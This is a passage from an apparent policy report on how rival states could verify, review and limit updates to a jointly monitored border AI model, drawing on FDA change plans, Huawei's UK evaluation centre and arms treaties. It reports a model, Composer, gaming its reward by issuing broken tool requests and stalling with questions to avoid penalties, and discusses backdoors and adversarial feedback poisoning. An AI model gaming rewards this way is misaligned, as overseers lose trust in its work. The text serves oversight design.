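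### Rules for memory and scaffold

MIRI's first draft treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This covers test-time training and probably the self-editing model. But the treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models, which matters for its limits on research, excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". That may be reasonable in a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but an agreement about border monitoring would also have to consider prompts, because a prompt can make a system classify a convoy as an attack.

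The two states could freeze the scaffold by hashing its standing instructions, tools and control software together with the weights. They could also freeze the memory, but then State A couldn't tell its model about a new crossing.

If State A may add to the memory, it has to keep a record of the additions. The network tap would miss a note written inside the guarded perimeter, so State A could commit to a hash of the memory before and after each request. If the system handles one request at a time, each "before" hash should match the previous "after" hash. State B can compare all 20,000 pairs a day without running the model. A mismatch would reveal a note added between requests, and rerunning a sample of requests would show whether the other notes came from the requests State A recorded.

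A log doesn't prevent a bad note from influencing the model, but a reset limits how long the influence lasts. If State A restores the approved memory every night, the note about white trucks can affect at most one day's requests. The reset also deletes useful corrections, so the states would need a short list of permanent notes that both have read and signed. They would also have to forbid State A from reloading the deleted notes under another name.

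Resets work especially well for test-time training. If State A returns the fast weights to signed starting values before each request, changing them is just one more step in producing the answer. A rerun that starts with the same values and processes the same footage should end with the same fast weights, provided the chips' arithmetic is repeatable. This could fit within a freeze if the agreement also fixes the learning rule, but inspectors would have to test the model with test-time training switched on, especially on long inputs.

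If changes to the fast weights carry over from one request to the next, checking the day's last answer could mean replaying the 19,999 requests before it. Saving and hashing those weights every hour would reduce that to about 830. A model like Hope would be harder to accommodate, because the states would have to decide which of its many update rates count as memory and which as permanent learning.

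### Twelve updates a day

When State A keeps changing the main weights, a freeze is impossible, and an update channel soon runs out of time. If each update waits for a review of fixed length, the number waiting is

updates per day × days of review

Cursor's five-hour cycle allows up to 4.8 updates a day. If each review took the 30 days allowed in MIRI's first draft, up to 144 updates would be under review at any time. At 12 updates a day, there would be 360.

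Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve this, because each version builds on the one before. If State B rejected today's update after 30 days, the 359 updates made in the meantime would all contain it. State A could wait for each approval before training the next update, but then it could make only about 12 a year instead of 4,380. It would also lose much of the benefit of live feedback. Jackson and colleagues update quickly so that the feedback comes from the model they are training, and they warn that older feedback makes training harder and increases the chance that the model will overdo a behaviour.

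Reviewers would also have to check whether a model had learned to avoid penalties instead of doing its task, as Composer did. Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a penalty. Later, it began asking users questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this change through monitoring and corrected the reward. A border model trained on officers' corrections might similarly learn to answer "unclear" whenever an incident was difficult.

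Live feedback would also let State B manipulate State A's model. State B controls many of the vehicles and drones that the model detects, so it could send harmless trucks along one route in an unusual formation every night for months. State A's officers would correctly mark them as harmless, and the model might learn to ignore the formation before State B used it for an attack. State A therefore has its own reasons to avoid training the model on live feedback from the border.

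### Approving a class of changes beforehand

The states could instead agree in advance on a kind of update and the tests it must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices that use AI, under what it calls a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things:

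- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again each time. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan may cover automatic and manual updates, whether they apply to every device or only to a single hospital or patient. The manufacturer must assess the changes individually and together, and any change outside the plan needs a new application.

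Fibresolve, a program that looks for a serious lung disease in chest scans, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers ran this version and the FDA-authorised one on the same 300 patients. The plan had set the limit in advance: the new version could be no more than ten percentage points worse at either detecting the disease or ruling it out.

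The new version detected 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for the old one. It correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. This improvement could easily be due to chance, but the test showed that the update was within the agreed limit. The developers kept the old version for patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

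The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment. The exemption is untested because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

Even in the United States, most manufacturers don't use change plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The FDA is also still working out how to handle more general models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper in which it asked how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The border model, which sorts drones and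 drafts diplomatic messages, is closer to those devices than to a program that gives one answer about a scan.

A border plan could allow State A to train a new adapter whenever State B introduces a drone that both states have added to a list. The update would have to reduce errors on that drone, keep errors on older drones within one point of the approved level, and change no verdicts on a set of convoy incidents. If it passed, State A could install it the same day and report the new hash. Similarly, MIRI's first draft lets its council grant exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for whole fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exceptions can include a presumption that larger training runs will be approved.

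The medical system requires more trust than the border states have in each other. Fibresolve's developers ran the comparison themselves, whereas State B would want the tests to run automatically in the sealed room, on incidents State A hasn't seen. If a copy of the border system processes 20,000 incidents a day, each test on 10,000 incidents would take 12 hours, so State A could install at most two updates a day unless it used more machines.

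State A could also exploit the speed of a pre-approved channel by trying harmful versions until one passed, as it could with random seeds. At 12 a day, 300 attempts would take only 25 days. The plan should therefore limit failed attempts and send State A back to full review when it reaches the limit.

Approving a class of updates also assumes that its members behave alike. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* treats a training method used with new data as a new recipe. It does so because one recipe that never failed at its original task failed in most runs after the researchers adapted it to a related task. A plan that worked for five models of surveillance drone might fail for the sixth, or for balloons. The states could define the class narrowly at first and widen it as they gain experience.

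### Forty small steps

A rule that no update may move a test score by more than half a point sounds strict. But if 40 updates each move it by half a point in the same direction, the total is

40 × 0.5 = 20 points

Random steps would mostly cancel, like the rounding errors in a training run, and typically add up to only about 3 points. But a model that learns from feedback is unlikely to move randomly, because the same reward pushes it the same way every time, as with Composer's growing tendency to ask questions. At 12 updates a day, 40 updates take less than four days.

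All 40 updates would pass if State B compared each version only with the last one, so the comparison with the original approved checkpoint needs its own limit. With a limit of two points, the fifth half-point step in the same direction would fail. The Fibresolve plan includes this safeguard by requiring a comparison with the version the FDA first authorised. Without it, four successive updates could each lose almost ten points and leave the program nearly 40 points worse.

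An update that corrects 20 verdicts and spoils 20 others leaves the total score unchanged, so the limit should apply to the number of changed verdicts on incidents that the updates were supposed to leave alone. State B should also test old skills as well as new ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) provides a simple design, in which a model is taught 20 facts one after another and tested on whether it can still use the earlier ones as it learns more. State B could do the same with drone types.

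The original checkpoint could also help while the system is running. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider how institutions run by advanced AI could keep the same goals for extremely long periods. They suggest, among other things, preserving copies of the original systems and consulting them later, so that the institution doesn't have to rely only on successors whose values may have drifted.

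State A could send each border incident involving a convoy to both the current model and the preserved original. If only the current model reported an attack, the patrol would hold until an officer had examined the evidence. Running both models on all 20,000 requests would only double the computing. The original would be unreliable on drones introduced after its inspection, so its output should be used only for incidents that the updates weren't meant to affect. The two models would also share any backdoor that the inspectors had missed at the start, and both could then report the same false attack.

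## Can rivals review each other's updates without blocking or spying?

State A can preserve its original model, prove how it trained each new version and test it, but it still needs State B's signature. State B may delay a useful update because the update would strengthen a rival. It may also use what its reviewers learn to fool the model. State A faces the same temptations whenever State B proposes an update.

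### When delay pays

State B has little reason to delay the drone update, because the false alarms endanger its own patrols. But if State A proposes an update that helps its model find vehicles hidden under trees, State B benefits from every week of delay. Its reviewers can keep asking for one more test, which from the outside looks much like honest caution.

State B's main reason to hold back is that its own updates need State A's signature. Suppose both states have one update waiting in every round of reviews. A state gains b when its own update goes through and g when it blocks its rival's. If State A notices the blocking after k rounds, it blocks all of State B's updates from then on. State B then does better by reviewing honestly if

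wᵏ > g / b

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is how much State B values the next round compared with this one, including the chance that there will be a next round. If blocking is worth 30% as much as an approved update and State A notices after one round, w has to be above 0.3 to deter State B from blocking. If State B can pass off its delays as caution for three rounds, w has to be above 0.67, so disguised delay is harder to deter than an open refusal.

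The threat also works only if both states want updates. If State B's model is running well and State A's needs a repair, State A has nothing to block in return.

### What a repair gives away

Suppose State A discovers that its model overlooks trucks under a certain kind of camouflage netting. It trains a repair on 800 recordings of such trucks and submits the repair to State B for review. State B now knows which netting hides trucks from the model. If the review takes seven weeks, State B can use the netting at the border for that long. A delay that looks like caution therefore gives State B more time to exploit the fault.

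State A's coastguard and army may use models built from the same general model, and these may have the same fault. The border agreement doesn't cover those models, so the netting may still hide State B's trucks from the army's model after State B approves the repair. State A could avoid this by repairing its other systems before it tells State B anything, but the border model would keep the fault in the meantime.

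Reviewers give away information as well. If State B's inspectors test every update on convoys carrying bridge parts, State A can guess what State B plans to move.

### Huawei's code in Oxfordshire

Britain spent years reviewing software from Huawei, a Chinese company it didn't fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the company's telecoms equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's permanent staff needed British security clearance. From 2014, a board chaired by a British official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, oversaw the centre's work.

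The reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, but telephone networks run binaries built from that code. Britain wanted proof that the binaries in its networks were built from the source code its reviewers had read. State B faces a similar problem when it tries to confirm that the weights on the border were trained on the approved data.

HCSEC first tried to match Huawei's source code to its binaries in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's head office had been sending only part of the code. By 2018 Huawei had produced a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it needed other software versions that the operators' networks didn't have. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) blamed Huawei's build process. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some tools could produce different binaries from the same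 code.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that HCSEC could match eight product builds by the end of 2019, but that each match was still a special project. Four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and Huawei's patches were very large, so HCSEC had to examine different code for each operator. State B would have the same difficulty if State A ran a different adapter at each border post.

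Reviewers need to test more than the fault they reported. In 2019 Huawei patched critical flaws in its broadband equipment on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off other security checks. The board treated this as poor engineering, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state was behind the defects.

HCSEC's experience also confirms that sharing findings can be dangerous. It normally told Huawei about a flaw at the same time as the British authorities and operators. In at least one case in 2019, it withheld the full details from Huawei so that Britain could protect its networks first.

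The inspected company also caused delays. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that HCSEC requested in 2020, though this did not disrupt the centre's work. American sanctions did more to make the review harder, even though the United States took no part in it. Huawei began replacing American components, which gave the reviewers new hardware to examine. In July 2020 the National Cyber Security Centre advised operators to stop buying certain products because it might no longer be able to vouch for them.

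The border states could probably match their updates more easily. A hash identifies the installed weights exactly, and both sides can repeat a four-minute training run. They should still confirm that a rerun gives identical weights before they rely on any update, because Britain waited most of a decade for Huawei to do something similar. Their task is harder in other ways. Huawei cooperated partly to sell equipment in Britain, and it had no power to review British equipment in return. HCSEC also examined each product about every two years and did not have to approve every patch.

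### Fifty-two requests to sell to Iran

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a procurement channel for countries that wanted to sell Iran nuclear goods or ordinary goods with possible nuclear uses. A working group of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States reviewed each proposal, with the European Union as coordinator. The group could recommend approval only by consensus. The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) sets a deadline for each step.

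| Step | Working days allowed |
|---|---|
| The working group reviews the proposal | 20, or 30 with an extension |
| Two or more members may appeal a negative recommendation | 5 |
| The deal's Joint Commission decides the appeal by consensus | 10 |
| The UN Security Council approves or refuses | 5 |

An undisputed proposal could therefore take up to 35 working days, or about seven weeks. With an appeal, the limit was ten weeks. *Sixteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2023), submitted to the Security Council in December, lists 52 proposals since the channel opened. The Council approved 37 and turned down five, and the countries concerned withdrew the other ten. The average proposal took 50 calendar days, close to the limit for an undisputed one.

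This is the best evidence that hostile governments can meet deadlines for reviewing sensitive requests. The working group continued after the United States left the deal in May 2018. The Joint Commission (2025) reported that the group had met 99 times by May 2025, although it had no proposals to review at that point.

An approval rate of 71% may still overstate how willing the reviewers were. Some of the ten withdrawn requests may effectively have been refused, and companies that expected a refusal may never have applied. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* says that many officials had expected a large number of requests but saw only 37 by June 2018, partly because banks were reluctant to finance trade with Iran. The border states might send each other more than 37 requests in a single year.

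Secrecy was incomplete. The *Statement on Confidentiality* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) required the participants to prevent unauthorised disclosure, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* listed the types of goods in the first 16 proposals, including machine tools and carbon fibre, and the industries they were meant for. Outsiders would learn from a similar list for the border which faults State A had been repairing.

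The channel handled shipments of goods, which are easier to judge than weights. A reviewer could look up a pump's specifications and its buyer, and the deal required a right to check where the pump went. Reviewers have no comparable specifications for what an adapter will do.

### Battleships and missiles

Two arms treaties limited changes to weapons that each side already had. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan capped their fleets. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists every battleship each navy could keep.

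The navies could rebuild these ships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines. They could add no more than 3,000 tons per ship, about 9% of the weight of the USS *Maryland*. With a few exceptions, they could not change the side armour or the size, number or general mounting of the main guns.

The treaty did not mention how high the guns could point. Raising a gun's maximum elevation makes its shells travel farther without changing its size or number. In December 1922 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, said that Britain had raised the maximum elevation of guns on some of its ships. Britain denied it, and Hughes withdrew the claim. The US Navy had meanwhile persuaded Congress to provide $6.5 million to raise the guns on 13 battleships. It then left the money unspent because, as the Navy Department admitted in a press statement, its claims about British gun ranges were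 exaggerated.

The State Department accepted that the treaty allowed the change, but Hughes feared that other countries would follow, according to the Dominion's *Gun Elevations* (1923). Hansard (1923) records that in May 1923 a British member of parliament asked his government to object to American and Japanese plans, but the government did not intend to. By July 1924 Britain had objected to the American plan, according to the newspaper report *Naval Armaments*.

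*The American Navy*, another newspaper report, describes how Hughes told Congress in January 1925 that raising the guns would not break the treaty but might encourage naval competition. President Coolidge (1925), in *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, opposed the work whether or not the treaty allowed it. He thought limits on weapons depended more on public support than on a treaty's wording. The US Navy raised the guns anyway when it rebuilt several ships from the late 1920s onward.

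SALT II, the arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed each side to modernise its existing intercontinental missiles but introduce only one new type. A missile counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) changed by more than 5%, if its number of stages changed, or if it switched between solid and liquid fuel.

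The treaty measured these changes against missiles tested by May 1, 1979, so a series of small changes couldn't add up to a large one. Comparing each update with the original checkpoint gives a border agreement the same protection.

However, the baseline has to be clear. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new missile, the SS-25, which the Soviet Union called a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13. The argument was largely about how much the SS-13 could carry, which the two sides had never measured together. The border states would avoid this particular argument because both would hold a hash of the original model and could rerun the model.

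The percentage limits also did not cover some of the most important improvements. A missile with better guidance could destroy far more targets without growing by even 1%, and SALT II did not limit accuracy. The naval treaty had the same gap, as gun elevation had shown. A cap on an adapter's rank would probably fail the same way, so a limit on changed verdicts would suit the border better.

SALT II also tried to balance checking and secrecy. Each side monitored the other's missile tests partly by intercepting the radio data the missiles sent back to engineers. The treaty allowed the sides to encrypt this data, except where encryption would prevent the other side from checking compliance. They then disagreed about what each needed to see. State A and State B would probably have the same argument about training data.

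SALT II never formally took effect. The US Senate did not vote on it, and in 1986 the United States stopped observing its limits.

### How long should a freeze last?

Neither treaty was meant to be permanent. The naval powers agreed to meet after eight years to consider new technology, and any of them could leave at the end of 1936 with two years' notice. SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985.

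The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained in 2001 why states often choose fixed terms for their agreements. They may expect everyone to gain without knowing who will gain most, and a fixed term lets them see how the gains are divided before they renegotiate. This makes most sense when the division of gains is very uncertain and renegotiating is easy, and less sense when so much else is changing that the states can't tell which gains came from the agreement.

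Koremenos's main example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy, were reluctant to renounce them forever, so the treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. In later work on a random sample of treaties, Koremenos found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to choose a fixed term.

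The border states face a lot of uncertainty, because neither knows whose AI will improve faster. A simple calculation shows how this affects the length of a freeze. Suppose that renegotiating and inspecting new models costs C. The frozen models cause no loss at first, but the yearly loss rises by k each year as they become outdated. For a freeze of T years, the average cost per year is

C / T + kT / 2

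The average annual cost is lowest when the term, T, is √(2C / k) years. If C is $20 million and k is $10 million, the best term is two years, which costs an average of $20 million a year. One-year and four-year terms would both cost $25 million a year. If the models became outdated four times as fast, the best term would fall to one year.

Short terms also make the first negotiation easier. In 1998 the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, because the terms will bind them for longer. But cooperation weakens as a known end date approaches. In the last round of reviews before the agreement expires, w is zero, so State B can block State A's update without risking future approvals. State A can foresee this and may start blocking a round earlier. The states could reduce the problem by negotiating the next term well before the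 current one ends.

They also need to settle in advance what happens if those talks fail. The Iran deal's final months show the danger. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to bring back earlier UN sanctions, which they say returned in September. China, Russia and Iran reject this and say the whole UN resolution expired on October 18, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). If the border states disagreed similarly about their freeze, State A might install a new model that State B considered illegal. A safer rule would let both keep using the last approved checkpoints for, say, six months after the end date, and forbid them from installing anything else.

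An update channel is another way to keep an agreement flexible, because the states can change the model without reopening the treaty. If the channel breaks down, they can negotiate again when the underlying freeze ends on its fixed date.

### Making delay and spying less rewarding

Sealed review protects files better than it protects what reviewers learn from them. Huawei's head office approved HCSEC's new building to hold all of Huawei's source code, and British officials approved the building's security, so a suspicious supplier and its reviewer can agree on one secure site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar site for AI, a data centre that both sides have verified and that returns results without revealing the underlying data. They think states could, with serious effort, verify rules on data-centre computing within a few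 years, but they expect verification to be much harder for AI in mobile weapons.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets a stricter standard, "filterability", under which the inspected state should be able to confirm what the reviewers collected, kept and passed on without trusting their promises. Daley considers this unproven against a determined state. He also warns that even harmless-looking reports can reveal patterns when combined with satellite images or records of power use. If State A usually submits one update every three months and then submits three in a week, State B can guess that something is badly wrong. A fixed schedule would hide the urgency, but a repair might have to wait for the next date.

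Deadlines help with delay more than with spying. If State B must give written reasons within 50 days, State A notices obstruction sooner, which lowers k in the earlier formula. But State B could still refuse every update on the last day, as any member of the Iran working group could have done by withholding its agreement.

Equal quotas would give State B more to lose by blocking State A's updates. Each state could be allowed to submit four updates a year, and the states could sign them in pairs, so that neither could install its own update until it had approved the other's. But if State A needed a repair soon after a submission date, it could wait almost three months for the next date. The average wait would be about 46 days, and if the review took as long as the average in the Iran channel, the average repair would take about 96 days in all.

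Quotas also give states a reason to describe new systems as changes to old ones. SALT II allowed each side one new missile type. The Soviet Union had already declared the SS-24 as its new type, so it had good reason to call the SS-25 a modernisation. With only four updates a year, State A would be tempted to describe a new model as a small repair. It might also put dozens of changes into one update, which would be as hard to review as Huawei's large patches. Equal quotas would also hurt the state whose model needed more repairs.

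A state could use an extra slot in an emergency and give up one of its later ones. In 2001, the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner similarly argued that escape clauses in trade agreements work best when the penalty for using them is large enough to discourage abuse but not so large that states never use them. Losing one of next year's updates might be about the right penalty for an emergency update to fix a serious fault, though it wouldn't discourage a state that was planning to attack.

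Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political, although they also found that bilateral arms treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. A neutral arbiter for AI would have difficulty hiring, because international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 or more. It would also have to keep revising its methods, because the researchers expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

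HCSEC gave an outsider a smaller role that would suit the border better. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei every year without judging its technical findings. Its auditors recorded late deliveries and checked who saw reports first. A border auditor could record missed deadlines, repeated requests for the same data and unexplained refusals. State A could then point to a pattern without proving what State B intended.

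The right to return to the old checkpoint helps after a bad update or a deadlock, but it does nothing about leakage. If State A has shown State B the recordings of trucks under netting and then has to go back to the old model, State B knows how to hide its trucks. The states should therefore keep several approved versions, so that State A can return to the newest one that includes the repair.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

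Even with these remedies, State B can't be certain that an update is safe or that State A is using only approved models. Daley argues that how much uncertainty a state accepts is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake with their instruments, but none had calculated that three inspections were too few and seven were enough. Each number reflected how much risk a government would accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

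If State B runs 300 audits and finds no violations, it can rule out a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but it must still decide whether 1% is acceptable. A government that fears an accidental war may accept that rate to get fewer false alarms, while one that fears a surprise attack may not.

Opponents of an agreement can take advantage of this. Daley writes that critics of a full test ban pointed to a way of muffling an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but critics assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. An opponent of the border agreement could likewise produce a backdoor that one particular test misses and demand full access to State A's training data. State A would refuse for fear of spying, and the opponent could present the refusal as evidence of cheating.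 Daley warns that better monitoring can make this worse, because tools that catch more violations may also reveal more secrets.

He suggests that rivals test verification methods together before they commit to treaty positions. Scientists from many countries did this for the later nuclear test ban, though their work took two decades. The border states could start with a model that neither uses for anything important. State A would hide a fault in some of its updates, and State B would try to find it under the proposed rules. State A would also record what else the reviewers could have learned. The two states could then discuss measured rates of missed faults and leaked secrets, and swap roles for the next trial.
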